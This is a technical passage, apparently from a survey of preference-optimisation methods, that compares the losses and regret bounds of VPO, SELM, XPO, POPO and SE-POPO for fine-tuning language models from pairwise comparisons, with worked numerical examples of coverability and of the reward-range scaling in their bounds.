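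One of their two experimental set-ups trained a small model to summarise posts. In this set-up, α was also divided by √(1 + number of training steps), so a starting value of 0.1 falls to 0.01 after 99 steps and to about 0.0014 after 5,000. The examples for the extra term came from a buffer of labelled responses. The other set-up used SELM's large rounds, but also tried drawing both responses from the current model instead of ranking one new response against a stored pair.

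Cen and colleagues leave two choices open for future work: how to set α without prior information, and which π_cal is best.

### Reversing the sign

In offline training, the same term is useful with the opposite sign. No new labels will arrive, so an overestimated reward stays overestimated, and the model may learn to write bad responses that the data happen not to cover. The safer rule is pessimism, which means relying on the least favourable reward estimate that fits the data. Offline VPO therefore minimises ℓ(r) + α·J*(r), and the loss becomes

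loss = (sum of the DPO losses of all pairs) − αβ · E[ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_cal

Training now raises the probability of responses from π_cal. If π_cal is the reference model, the term is another penalty for moving away from it. If π_cal consists of the chosen responses in the dataset, the term is supervised fine-tuning on those responses, which other researchers had already added to DPO to keep their probability from falling. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a tutorial that covers VPO, describes the two versions as pushing the model away from π_cal online and towards it offline.

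Cen and colleagues show that the offline version of VPO is pessimistic in the standard sense. It is equivalent to scoring each candidate model with the reward function that is worst for that model among those that fit the data reasonably well, then choosing the model with the highest score. Again, VPO doesn't need to compute the set of reward functions that fit. With linear rewards and N labelled pairs, the gap to the best model shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, provided that the dataset covers the relevant features. In their offline test on multiple-choice science questions, DPO's accuracy fell after about 1,000 training steps, while VPO's did not.

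### What the regret bound guarantees

For online VPO, Cen and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, that true and estimated rewards stay between −C and C, and that π_cal is fixed. The total regret over T rounds is then, up to logarithmic factors, at most on the order of

exp(2C + C/β) · √(κdT)

Here κ is the largest ratio of π_cal's probability for a response to the reference model's probability for the same response. It equals 1 if the two distributions are the same, and it can be very large if π_cal often produces responses that the reference model hardly ever produces.

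Regret grows with √T, so the average shortfall per round shrinks as 1/√T. VPO matches the rate that UCB achieves in ordinary bandit problems, without using explicit uncertainty estimates. Collecting M pairs per round instead of one reduces the bound by a factor of √M. The √T rate is no longer remarkable, because a later analysis gave greedy sampling a log T bound, which grows more slowly.

The exponential factor is a bigger limitation. With C = 1/2, it is about 400 at β = 0.1 and 60,000 at β = 0.05. The number of rounds the bound requires for a given average shortfall grows with the square of this factor, so halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the required rounds by about 22,000. The guarantee therefore does not show that VPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that makes passive exploration slow in the worst case.

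The dependence on β enters where the proof compares responses from the current model with responses from π_cal. VPO draws both members of each pair from the current model, which by then may write some of π_cal's typical responses up to exp(2C/β) times less often than the reference model did. The labels then provide little information about the responses that set the zero point of the reward. The result is an upper bound, so VPO may do much better, as it does in the two-response construction. But XPO provided the proof that deliberate exploration can avoid exponentially many labels.

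### Deriving SELM

Zhang and colleagues motivate SELM with an example in which two reward functions fit the labelled responses equally well, but one also has a high peak in a region without data. Ordinary fitting doesn't favour either one. SELM favours the one with the peak, so that the model writes a response from that region and the labeller can check whether the reward there is really high.

In its simplest form, SELM looks for the reward function r that maximises

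α · (highest reward that r gives to any response) − (loss of r on the labelled pairs)

Zhang and colleagues make two changes to this. They measure the reward of the model's responses relative to the average reward of the reference model's responses, and they add the usual KL penalty. The result is a problem with two levels. The outer level chooses a reward function, and for each reward function the inner level chooses the model that maximises

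F(π; r) = E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from π_ref

Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt now changes r(x, y) and r(x, y′) equally, so their difference, and therefore F, stays the same. This is why SELM doesn't need a separate calibration condition.

The subtracted reward does not depend on π, so the solution to the inner problem is the familiar optimal model. Putting it back into F gives

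F = E[ β log Z(x) ] − E[ r(x, y′) ], with y′ drawn from π_ref

The last step replaces r with the implicit reward, β log( π / π_ref ). For this reward function the probabilities already sum to one without rescaling, so Z(x) = 1 and the first term disappears. What remains is −β times the average of log( π / π_ref ) under the reference model, and the loss to minimise is

loss = (average DPO loss per pair) + αβ · E[ log π(y | x) ], with y drawn from π_ref

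This is the VPO loss with π_cal set to the reference model, except that SELM averages over the pairs, whereas VPO sums over them. The same value of α therefore has a different effect in the two papers.

### How SELM's extra term acts during training

The gradient of the new term lowers the log-probability of each response in proportion to how often the reference model writes it. Zhang and colleagues rewrite this as an average over the current model's own responses, each weighted by exp(−implicit reward / β). This weight equals π_ref/π, so it is 2 for a response that training has made half as likely and 0.1 for one it has made ten times as likely. They conclude that the term steers the model towards responses with a high implicit reward.

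The conclusion is right, but the weights alone do not establish it. The current model writes the first response half as often as the reference model and the second ten times as often, which cancels the weights exactly. The effect arises because probabilities must sum to one. If training could adjust each response's score independently, the net push on a response would be proportional to π − π_ref. Responses that the current model writes more often than the reference model would rise further, and those it writes less often would fall further. A response whose probability is the same under both models would get no push of its own.

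At the start of each round, the model in training is identical to the reference model, so the exact gradient of the extra term is zero. The DPO loss has to move the model first, and the extra term then amplifies the movement. The term still affects individual training steps from the beginning, because each step estimates the average from a small sample of responses, but these effects cancel on average. Cen and colleagues' experiments use only the rejected responses in the term, and lowering the probability of only those responses changes the model from the first step.

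Zhang and colleagues also point out that in ordinary DPO, the distance from the reference model π_ref affects only the size of each pair's update, whereas the new term adds a direction of its own. They expect the term's influence to fade as feedback accumulates, because ignoring the labels increases the loss by more and more. That holds if the loss is summed over a growing dataset, but the practical algorithm averages the DPO loss over one round's pairs and keeps α constant, so the term's influence doesn't automatically fade in later rounds.

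### The practical SELM algorithm

Each of SELM's three rounds uses its own portion of the preference dataset and has four steps:

1. For every prompt in the portion, the reference model writes one new response.
2. A ranking model orders the new response and the two stored ones. The best becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one.
3. Training minimises the DPO loss on these pairs plus α times the average log-probability of the new responses.
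4. The trained model becomes the reference model for the next round.

Step 3 uses a single new response per prompt to estimate the average over everything the reference model might write, and α absorbs the factor β. If that response ranks last, the DPO loss and the extra term both lower its probability. If it ranks first, the DPO loss raises its probability while the extra term lowers it. If it ranks second, it is left out of the pair, so the labels don't directly affect it, but the extra term still makes it less likely.

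The extra term can improve only the data collected in later rounds. After round one, it makes the model more exploratory, so the model writes different responses in round two, which the ranking model then ranks. In round three, the term changes the final model in the same way, but no more labels are collected to correct the resulting mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues chose α from four values between 0.0001 and 0.005 by comparing the average reward on held-out prompts. They settled on 0.001 for Zephyr-7B, which had first gone through one round of plain DPO, and 0.0001 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In their tests, a version of step 2 that compared the new response only with the stored chosen one worked less well. With plain DPO, updating the reference model each round but keeping the original pairs also did worse, so the new responses themselves matter.

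Their regret bound applies to a different algorithm, closer to XPO. That algorithm keeps the pairs from all earlier rounds and draws one response from the current model and the other from the reference model. The bound grows with √T, but it contains a factor of e^L, where L is the largest log-ratio between any candidate model and the reference model. If rewards span a range of 1 and β = 0.1, L can reach 10, which makes the factor about 22,000.

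| | What the extra term pushes down | Where those responses come from | What happens to the reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO, in theory | Typical responses under π_cal | A fixed distribution, chosen before training | Stays the same |
| VPO, in the language-model experiments | Rejected responses | The model in training, which wrote them in the course of the run | Stays the same in the published algorithm; in the runs with large rounds, training continues from the previous round's model |
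| SELM, in practice | One new response per prompt, whatever its rank | The current reference model, at the start of each round | The newly trained model replaces it after every round |

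## XPO and coverage: how many comparisons exploration needs

VPO's regret bound grows exponentially in 1/β, so it does not show that deliberate exploration saves labels when β is small. The bound for XPO (exploratory preference optimisation) does show this, even though XPO's loss is almost the same as VPO's and SELM's. Xie and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons XPO needs depends on how widely the candidate models differ in what they write, not on how often the reference model writes good responses.

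### One round of XPO

Each round follows the online DPO loop, with two changes. The second response of each pair, y′, comes from the reference model instead of the current model, and training minimises

loss = (sum of the DPO losses of all pairs) + α · (sum of log π(y′ | x) over all second responses)

The reference model stays the same throughout. At the end, XPO returns whichever of its models does best on validation data.

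Xie and colleagues describe the new loss as a one-line change to online DPO. The extra term needs no additional samples, because it reuses the second responses from the comparisons. XPO's α corresponds to the product αβ in the formulas for VPO and SELM.

As in SELM, when the reference model's response wins its comparison, the DPO loss raises that response's log-probability and the extra term lowers it. At the start of training, the strengths of these effects are β/2 and α respectively, so the DPO loss has the stronger effect if α is less than β/2.

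### A response as a sequence of token choices

The analyses of VPO and SELM treat a complete response as a single action, while Xie and colleagues treat it as a sequence of choices. The state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token, which is appended to form the new state. The two descriptions are equivalent for text, but the second gives a meaning to the probability of each token.

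Let V(s) be the highest reward, minus the KL penalty, that any model can still obtain from state s onwards. For the optimal model, every token satisfies

β log[ π_opt(token | s) / π_ref(token | s) ] = (reward of the token) + V(next state) − V(s)

The optimal model therefore raises the probability of tokens that improve the outlook and lowers the probability of tokens that worsen it. Adding this up over a whole response cancels all the intermediate values, which leaves

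β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] = r(x, y) − V(x)

For example, suppose the achievable value is 0.5 at the prompt and 0.7 after the first token, and the response ends at the second token with a reward of 1. The two tokens have implicit rewards of 0.2 and 0.3, which sum to 0.5, the final reward minus the value at the prompt. The value at the prompt, V(x), equals β log Z(x) in the derivation of DPO.

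Any other model satisfies the equation only up to an error at each token, called the Bellman error. This is the difference between the value the model's probabilities imply for the token and the sum of the token's reward and the value they imply for the next state. DPO never computes these errors, but if a model predicts the labels well, its errors must add up to nearly the same total for both responses in a pair.

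### Why the extra term is optimistic

The equation for whole responses can be rearranged to give the achievable value:

V(x) = r(x, y) − β log[ π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

For the optimal model, every response gives the same V(x), so an ordinary response from the reference model is enough to calculate it. Because the true reward of that response is fixed, a model that makes it less likely implies a higher V(x). Suppose an ordinary answer has a reward of 0.5 and β = 0.1. A model that writes this answer as often as the reference model does implies that the best achievable value is 0.5, while one that writes it 20 times less often implies 0.8. The second model can only be optimal if there are much better answers than this one.

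In the two-response construction behind Proposition 2.1, A has a reward of 1 and B, which is far more common, has a reward of 1/2. The reference model implies an achievable value of 0.5, while the optimal model implies 0.875. The extra term therefore breaks the tie in favour of the optimal model, and the next comparison pairs A with B.

XPO must also give up its optimism about a response when that optimism is wrong. Suppose A's reward is really 0, and training chooses between two models, the first optimal if that reward were 1 and the second optimal for the true reward. The second responses are nearly all B, so every round the extra term lowers the first model's loss relative to the second's by 0.375·α/β. Each comparison of A with B raises it by 0.122 on average. If α is more than about a third of β, the comparisons never outweigh the extra term, and XPO keeps writing A forever. If α is smaller,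 XPO returns to A just often enough to balance the two effects, in a fraction 3α/β of all rounds. With α = β/100, that is 3% of rounds, however long the run. A longer run therefore needs a smaller α, or these repeated tests will limit its average performance.

### Coverability

The theorem measures the difficulty of exploration by coverability. For a single prompt, the definition is

C_cov = min over μ of { max over π and y of π(y) / μ(y) }

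Here π ranges over the candidate models training can choose from, y ranges over all responses, and μ can be any distribution over responses. Coverability is small if some fixed distribution gives reasonable weight to every response that any candidate might produce. Nobody has to find this distribution or sample from it, because μ appears only in the proof. Kim, Yun and colleagues call this measure best-case coverage.

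The reference model's coverage coefficient uses the same ratio with μ fixed at π_ref. In the two-response construction, it is about 518 at β = 0.02 and 268,000 at β = 0.01, because the optimal model nearly always writes A and the reference model hardly ever does. Coverability is just under 2 at either β, because a distribution that gives A and B probability 1/2 each covers both candidates.

A more even reference model would not solve the problem. In an appendix, Xie and colleagues extend their lower bound to K responses, only one of which is good. Any reference model must give some response a probability of at most 1/K. If that response is the good one, online DPO can fail for K/2 rounds, where K can be as large as exp(1/(8β)). The candidates are again the reference model and the optimal model, so coverability is still at most 2.

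Coverability for one prompt is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any candidate gives each response. With many prompts, it is the average of these sums. Suppose the candidates mix ten styles of explanation, including plain paragraphs, verse, and dialogues between a teacher and a child, in different proportions, but within each style they all write exactly as the reference model does. Coverability is then at most 10, even if the reference model writes a dialogue only once in ten thousand samples.

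Coverability is much larger if the candidates can favour individual responses. If any one of a million unrelated responses might be the best, and for each one there is a candidate that always writes it, coverability is a million. Optimism can't help much there, since a learner has to try the responses one by one.

If the set of candidate models is unrestricted, the advantage over the reference model disappears. Suppose training can choose any model whose probabilities stay within a factor of 22,000 of the reference model's, which is the range needed for rewards between 0 and 1 at β = 0.1. Nearly every long text has a probability far below 1 in 22,000, so the highest probability a candidate can give it is 22,000 times the reference model's. Summed over all texts, these highest probabilities come to 22,000. Coverability then equals the reference model's coverage coefficient, and both grow exponentially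 in 1/β.

XPO's guarantee is therefore better than one based on the reference model only if the candidate models share some structure. Xie and colleagues note that coverability can be small when the candidates are highly correlated, but they don't estimate it for a real language model. Neural networks generalise across responses, so their coverability is probably well below the unrestricted value, but how far below is unknown.

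A more general version of the theorem replaces coverability with the sequential extrapolation coefficient, which measures how long models that fit past comparisons can keep mispredicting new ones. With a fixed reference model, the coefficient is never larger than coverability, up to a logarithmic factor. If rewards are a weighted sum of d known features, the coefficient is roughly proportional to d, however many responses there are. The number of comparisons then grows with d², because the number of candidates also depends on d.

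### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.1 assumes that labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and makes two assumptions about the candidates:

- One of the candidates is the optimal model.
- No candidate gives any response an implicit reward larger than V_max in absolute value. Equivalently, each candidate's probability for a response is within a factor of exp(V_max/β) of the reference model's.

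The first assumption requires the network to be able to represent the optimal model, which can be very different from the reference model when β is small. V_max is on the same scale as rewards, and Xie and colleagues expect it to be at most about R_max, the reward range, in simple model classes.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best model from T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

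(V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²(T) / T )

Here |Π| is the number of candidate models. Leaving out the logarithms of T, the number of comparisons needed changes as follows:

| Change | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| Half the permitted shortfall | 4 times as many |
| Twice the coverability | Twice as many |
| The square of the number of candidates | About twice as many |
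| A reward range of 2 instead of 1 | About 220 times as many, if V_max doubles too |
| Half the β | No direct change, though coverability may rise |

The exponential dependence on the reward range is a serious weakness. Xie and colleagues considered it intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) later reduced it to polynomial.

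XPO's main advance is that its bound has no explicit exp(1/β) term. In the two-response construction, the number of rounds in which online DPO can fail rises from 134,000 at β = 0.01 to 36 billion at β = 0.005, while XPO's bound stays the same. Unlike a bound containing exp(1/β), XPO's also allows β to shrink gradually as T grows, so that the penalised objective approaches plain reward. If coverability does not grow too large, the theorem then guarantees nearly the highest possible reward.

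The theorem is more useful for these growth rates than for the numbers themselves. If the unspecified constant is 1 and all logarithms are left out, it requires about 13,000 comparisons to bring the shortfall in the two-response construction down to 1/8, though XPO actually reaches the optimal model there after one round. For a real network, the logarithm of the number of candidates, log|Π|, is itself very large. It is about 89 billion for a model with 8 billion 16-bit weights if every possible setting of the weights counts as a separate candidate, while published experiments use tens of thousands of comparisons. Counting candidates this way surely overstates the difficulty, but the theorem offers no better count.

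The theorem's value for α is proportional to β/√(T·C_cov), so using it would also require knowing the coverability C_cov and the run length T in advance. The value is smaller for longer runs, as it should be, judging by the example with a mistaken belief about A.

The proof bounds the average shortfall over all rounds, which is stronger than a bound for the best model alone. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) uses this stronger bound to show that XPO can serve as the online learning component of a larger algorithm.

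### The idea of the proof

The proof splits a model's shortfall into two parts. For any candidate π, the shortfall J(π_opt) − J(π) equals

E_ref[ β log π(y′) − β log π_opt(y′) ] + ( E_π[ e(y) ] − E_ref[ e(y′) ] )

where J is the average reward minus the KL penalty, E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses, E_π is an average over π's own responses, and e is the implicit reward of a response under π minus its true reward.

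The first part is the true achievable value minus the achievable value that π implies, so it is negative when π is too optimistic. The second part measures how badly π predicts the difference in reward between its own responses and the reference model's. Comparisons between the two can reveal this error.

We can check this numerically with the two-response construction, using the reference model as π and setting A's reward to 1. The second part is zero because both averages are over the same responses, so the first part accounts for the whole shortfall of about 0.375. Passive exploration fails here because no label can reveal an error in the first part.

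Now let A's reward be 0, and let π be the model that would be optimal if A's reward were 1. This model overstates the achievable value by 0.375, so the first part is −0.375. Its prediction error is 1.0, so the total shortfall is 0.625. Every comparison of A with B is evidence of the error.

XPO's loss controls both parts together. The extra term keeps the first part small, and the DPO loss penalises prediction errors. Since the optimal model is among the candidates, the model that minimises the loss must have a loss no higher than the optimal model's, apart from sampling error.

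The remaining gap is that the DPO loss measures prediction errors on responses from earlier models, while the shortfall depends on errors on the current model's responses, which may be very different. Coverability closes this gap. A response y counts as unfamiliar until the probabilities that all models so far have given it add up to C_cov·μ(y). Since no single candidate gives y a probability above C_cov·μ(y), the probabilities that successive models give to unfamiliar responses can add up to at most 2·C_cov over the run. With a coverability of 2, that is equivalent to four rounds of entirely unfamiliar responses. After that, the past comparisons contain enough similar responses to limit the error on new ones.

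This argument works only if the second response comes from the same distribution every round. Past and present pairs then differ only in the distribution of their first response, which is what coverability describes.

### From the theorem to a training run

The theorem assumes that each round finds the model with the lowest loss, but gradient descent may not find it. Even for the simplest models, whose log-probabilities are linear in known features before normalisation, the loss is non-convex, so training can stop at a suboptimal point. The extra term makes the loss non-convex, since the DPO loss alone is convex for these models. Xie and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as β approaches zero. The loss becomes convex only when β is at least about as large as the reward range, but practitioners usually set β to a tenth of that or less.

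The two-response construction also shows this difficulty if we replace its two fixed candidates with a single adjustable number, the difference between the implicit rewards of A and B. Training starts at the reference model, where this difference is zero. While the data contain only B, the DPO loss is flat. The slope of the extra term is (α/β)·π(A), so its pull towards A is proportional to how often the model already writes A. At β = 0.01, the initial pull is 1/268,000 of what it would be if the model always wrote A. The loss is still lowest at the far end of the range, where the difference most favours A, but it is almost flat near the start. Plain gradient descent can therefore take exponentially long to get there, so the exponential burden shifts from labels to computation.

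This fits the result of Foster and colleagues that algorithms which sample from the model cannot avoid the extra computation that poor coverage requires. Xie and colleagues leave a full analysis of the loss for future work. Until someone provides one, the theorem describes what XPO could learn from a given number of labels if the optimisation succeeded, but doesn't guarantee that a training run will succeed.

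The requirement of deterministic transitions is much easier to meet. Ordinary text generation meets it because each token the model chooses leads to only one possible next state. A conversation does not meet it if a user may answer the same message in different ways, and neither does a task in which the model calls a search engine whose results vary. In those cases, a response can receive a high reward through luck, the values no longer cancel along each individual sequence, and Xie and colleagues believe the DPO loss would need further changes.

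The number of rounds is a bigger obstacle. The main theorem has one comparison per round, but the appendix also covers batches. With T rounds of K comparisons each, the bound on the shortfall becomes a constant times

V_max · C_cov / T + (V_max + R_max) · exp(2R_max) · √( C_cov · log(|Π|T/δ) · log²(T) / (KT) )

Larger batches reduce only the second term. The first term reflects unfamiliar responses. A whole batch comes from one model, so if that model overrates dialogues, the batch may contain thousands of bad ones before training can correct the error. XPO then needs another round to test the next style. With ten styles, V_max = 1 and a target shortfall of 0.1, the first term requires about 100 rounds.

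Three rounds are therefore too few for the guarantee to mean much. In the two-response construction, the first term alone would be 0.25 after three rounds, twice the shortfall of 1/8 in Proposition 2.1. In a 2024 preprint, Xie and colleagues tested XPO with three rounds of about 20,000 prompts each and found small gains over plain iterative DPO on chat tests. They describe the pairs as coming from the current model, whereas the theorem requires one response in each pair to come from the reference model. The experiment tests whether the extra term is useful in an ordinary training pipeline, but it does not test the theorem. The 2025 conference version omits the experiment and describes the paper's focus as purely theoretical.

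### SELM's bound

The first version of *Self-Exploring Language Models* had no regret bound. Zhang and colleagues added one in the second version using the proof technique of Xie and colleagues, and they state that the technique is not their own contribution. Their proof splits the shortfall into the same two parts, but it replaces coverability with a version of the generalised eluder coefficient. Like the sequential extrapolation coefficient, this coefficient relates errors on past comparisons to errors on new ones. With d features, it is at most about d.

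The important difference is what they assume about the candidates. Xie and colleagues bound the implicit reward, which is β times the log-ratio between a candidate and the reference model. Zhang and colleagues bound the log-ratio itself by L, the exponent in their regret bound. L can reach 1/β when the reward range is 1, so the exponential dependence on 1/β returns. The printed theorem has a factor of exp(L), but the last steps of the proof support only exp(2L).

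The following table gives the exponential factor in each regret bound for a reward range of 1.

| Method | Factor | At β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPO | exp(1 + 1/(2β)) | 400 | 60,000 |
| XPO | exp(2) | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| SELM, as its proof supports | exp(2/β) | 485 million | 2 × 10^17 |

The exponential factor in 1/β in SELM's bound probably comes from the proof rather than the method. The DPO loss multiplies every log-ratio by β before applying the sigmoid, so the labels depend on differences in implicit reward, which stay small even when the log-ratios are large. If the reference model stays fixed, the algorithm that Zhang and colleagues analyse is essentially XPO, which has a bound without the exponential factor by Theorem 3.1.

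However, their pseudocode replaces the reference model after every round, while the proof assumes it stays fixed. Taken literally, the pseudocode draws both responses from the newest model starting in the second round. The version of SELM that Zhang and colleagues ran differs even more from the algorithm in the proof, and neither theorem covers it.

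## The choice of the second response, and large differences in reward

XPO pairs every response from the current model with one from the reference model. As the current model improves, it eventually wins nearly all of these comparisons, and the labels no longer show which of its responses are best. This is why XPO's bound depends exponentially on the reward range.

### How much one label reveals

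Suppose a plain-paragraph explanation of why the sky is blue has a reward of 0, and the current model writes two kinds of dialogue, with rewards of 5 and 6. The first kind beats the paragraph 99.3% of the time, and the second beats it 99.8% of the time. Telling these rates apart takes a great many labels. If raters compare the two dialogues with each other instead, the better one wins 73% of the time, and a few dozen labels are enough to show which is better.

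Under the Bradley–Terry model, the information that one label provides about a reward gap z is the slope of the sigmoid at z, σ(z)·(1 − σ(z)). The slope is 1/4 when the two rewards are equal and shrinks roughly as e^(−z) when the gap is large. The number of labels needed to estimate the gap to a given precision is inversely proportional to this slope.

| Gap in reward | How often the better response wins | Inverse of the slope | Labels needed to estimate the gap to within about 0.5 |
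|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 5.1 | 20 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 150 | 600 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 | 88,000 |

(The last column uses a standard error of 0.5.)

Comparing a novel response with a poor one is sometimes useful. If nobody knows whether dialogues are much better or much worse than paragraphs, the first label almost settles it. Further comparisons of this kind are wasteful, because the learner then needs to know how good the dialogues are, and these comparisons reveal little about that.

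The difficulty also depends on whether the responses that easily beat the poor one differ from each other in a way that matters, as when two proofs are both correct but one is much clearer. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, the conference version of the paper that introduced SE-POPO, gives questions with objectively correct answers as an example of heavily skewed preferences. If every answer to such a question is simply right or wrong, the difficulty doesn't arise, because one comparison between a right answer and a wrong one identifies the right one and leaves nothing more to learn.

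Many experiments use a reward model that always picks the response with the higher score. Such labels contain no noise, which makes this problem worse. Both dialogues then beat the paragraph every time, so comparing them with the paragraph can't show which dialogue is better, however many comparisons are collected.

The slope of the sigmoid affects both how many labels training needs and how fast it converges. *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization* (Shi, Zhou and Du, 2024) analyses a simplified model that has a separate adjustable score for each response, with comparison responses drawn uniformly and no sampling noise. If all rewards lie within 1 of each other, the first training step leaves an error of at most 0.214 in any difference between rewards, and later steps shrink the error geometrically. The 0.214 is 1 minus four times the slope at a gap of 1. The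 same calculation for gaps of up to 5 gives 0.973, so the first step is only guaranteed to remove about 2.7% of the error.

### How exp(R_max) enters the bounds

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace the exponential factor to one step that earlier proofs share. These proofs bound the regret by the errors in the model's implied rewards. The labels, however, only limit the errors in its predicted preferences. To get from one to the other, the proofs use

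error in reward ≈ error in preference / slope of the sigmoid at the true gap

When the gap in reward is as large as R_max, this multiplies the error by about exp(R_max). The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so the number needed grows by a factor of about exp(2R_max).

Chen and colleagues argue that this limitation comes from the algorithms themselves and not only from a loose proof. Their argument is informal, and they don't prove a lower bound, but a three-response example supports it. In the example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 10, 0 and 9 and no features in common, and every comparison is against B. C then loses about once in 8,100 comparisons, and A about once in 22,000. A learner needs tens of thousands of labels to tell that A is better, and if it keeps choosing C in the meantime, it gets 1 less reward per round than it would with A. An exploration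 bonus can make the learner try both A and C, but it cannot make comparisons with B more informative.

Most of the theory on greedy sampling assumes a narrow range of rewards, which hides this problem. Wu, Yang and colleagues also compare with the reference model, but their rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the inverse slope never exceeds 5.1 and the comparison does little harm.

### A bonus for predicted wins

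SE-POPO is built from a simpler algorithm, POPO (preference-incentive online preference optimisation). Like VPO, SELM and XPO, POPO chooses an optimistic reward function, but it measures optimism differently. The earlier methods favour reward functions under which the best achievable reward is high. POPO favours those that predict a high chance of beating the comparison sampler, the model that writes the second response. It minimises

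ℓ(r) − α · G(r), where G(r) = E[ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ) ]

Here ℓ(r) is the usual loss on the labelled pairs, y comes from the optimal model for r, and y′ comes from the comparison sampler, π_sam.

If an estimate gives dialogues a reward 5 higher than the sampler's paragraphs, raising the dialogues' reward by another 5 adds 5 to a bonus based on reward but less than 0.007 to G. The change in G is small because the predicted win rate was already 99.3%. POPO therefore does little to favor estimates with differences this large, which comparisons with this sampler could hardly confirm or refute. Since G depends only on differences in reward, POPO, like SELM, needs no calibration condition.

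The theory measures POPO by its preference regret. In each round, this is the chance that the best response beats the sampler's response, minus the chance that the current model's response does. Over T rounds, Chen and colleagues prove that the total is at most a constant times

√( dT · log(T/d) · log(|R|/δ) ) + βT · C_KL

where d is the number of features that determine preferences, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. C_KL is the KL divergence from the reference model to a model that always writes the best response. If that response has a probability of one in a million, C_KL is about 13.8.

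The first term contains no exponential factor. If the sampler were a strong outside model such as GPT-4o, POPO's win rate against it would quickly reach nearly the highest that any candidate could achieve. But a high win rate against a poor sampler does little to guarantee high reward. In the three-response example, a model that always writes C has a win rate against B within 0.00008 of the best possible, yet its reward is still 1 too low. So POPO on its own still needs exponentially many comparisons to guarantee high reward, as the earlier methods do.

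### Replacing the sampler: SE-POPO

SE-POPO (POPO with a self-updated sampler) runs POPO several times, keeping the sampler fixed within each run. The first run uses the reference model as the sampler, and each later run uses a model picked at random from the previous run's models.

Suppose the first sampler's responses have a reward of 0 and the best response has a reward of 10, so the best response wins almost every time. A fairly short run of POPO might produce a model whose win rate against the sampler is within 25 percentage points of that, or about 75%. If all the model's responses are equally good, their reward is then about 1.1 higher than the sampler's. When this model becomes the new sampler, the best response still wins almost every comparison, so another short run raises the reward by about the same amount. These gains continue until the sampler's reward is within about 1 of the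 best response's. Comparisons between good responses are then close enough to be informative, and a final run can make the remaining corrections.

The alternative is one long run against the original sampler. To come within 1 of the best reward, the policy's win rate against that sampler would have to be within 0.00008 of the best possible. By the same bound, this takes about ten million times as many comparisons as getting within 0.25 of the best possible win rate. The bound overstates the increase, because labels are less noisy when one side nearly always wins, but the inverse slopes still suggest a factor of several thousand.

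Chen and colleagues make the argument precise with Lemma 4.1. Let y* be the best response, y the current model's response and y′ the sampler's. If y is at most 1 better than y′, then

r(y*) − r(y) ≤ 20 · R_max · [ P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′) ]

So a small shortfall in win rate guarantees a small shortfall in reward, with a factor of R_max in place of exp(R_max). The best response may be far better than y′, but the current response may not. The lemma assumes R_max is at least 1, and its proof has three cases:

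- If y* beats y′ more than 80% of the time, the two win rates differ by at least 5 percentage points, because y wins at most 73% of the time. The shortfall in reward can't exceed R_max, so the inequality holds.
- If y beats y′ less than 45% of the time, the win rates again differ by at least 5 points, because y* is at least as good as y′ and so wins at least half the time.
- Otherwise, both responses are between 0.5 worse and 1.5 better than y′. The sigmoid's slope in this range is at least 0.149, so the shortfall in reward is at most about 7 times the difference in win rates.

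The three-response example shows why the condition is necessary. With B as y′ and C as y, the right-hand side is about 0.016, but the actual shortfall is 1.

The lemma also makes it possible to track progress from run to run. Say that a sampler is on schedule for a prompt if, after k runs, its response is within R_max − k of the best. If the old sampler was on schedule and the new one has fallen behind, the new response can't be more than 1 better than the old one, so the lemma applies. The new response is also more than 1 short of the best, so this can happen only in a fraction of cases proportional to R_max·e, where e is the average preference regret per round of the run. These fractions add up over about R_max runs to R_max²·e. Each failure can cost up to R_max in reward, so the final shortfall is on the order of R_max³·e. Because e shrinks as √(d/T), each run needs about d·R_max⁶/ε² comparisons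 for a shortfall of ε. Over all runs, the total is on the order of

d · R_max⁷ · log(|R|/δ) / ε²

up to further logarithmic factors. A seventh power is still steep, but far less so than an exponential. When the reward range doubles from 1 to 2, SE-POPO's bound grows by a factor of 128 and XPO's by about 220. When it doubles from 5 to 10, SE-POPO's again grows by a factor of 128 and XPO's by about 2 billion. Chen and colleagues thereby answer a question that Xie and colleagues had left open.

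### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes linear preferences, meaning that for every candidate reward function, the probability that y beats y′ is a weighted sum of d known features of the pair. This holds if, for example, only an answer's style matters and there are ten styles. One feature for each ordered pair of styles is then enough, apart from rescaling, so d is 100. The assumption doesn't generally hold when the rewards themselves are a weighted sum of features, because the sigmoid that converts reward differences into preference probabilities is nonlinear.

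In an appendix, Chen and colleagues replace d with a preference-based version of the generalised eluder coefficient, the measure used in SELM's bound. The rest of the proof is unchanged. But they don't calculate this coefficient for Bradley–Terry preferences with a large reward range, and the extended result is polynomial in R_max only if the coefficient is.

β is a further restriction. SE-POPO's bound counts the true reward without a KL penalty, so any fixed β leaves a permanent error of up to β·R_max³·C_KL, times a constant. The theorem removes this error by requiring C_KL to be bounded and β to shrink faster than 1/√T. With 20,000 comparisons, 1/√T is 0.007, whereas Chen and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments.

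### The practical loss

Replacing r with the implicit reward turns POPO's objective into a loss for the language model:

loss = (sum of the DPO losses of all pairs) − α · E[ σ( β log[ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] − β log[ π(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ] ) ]

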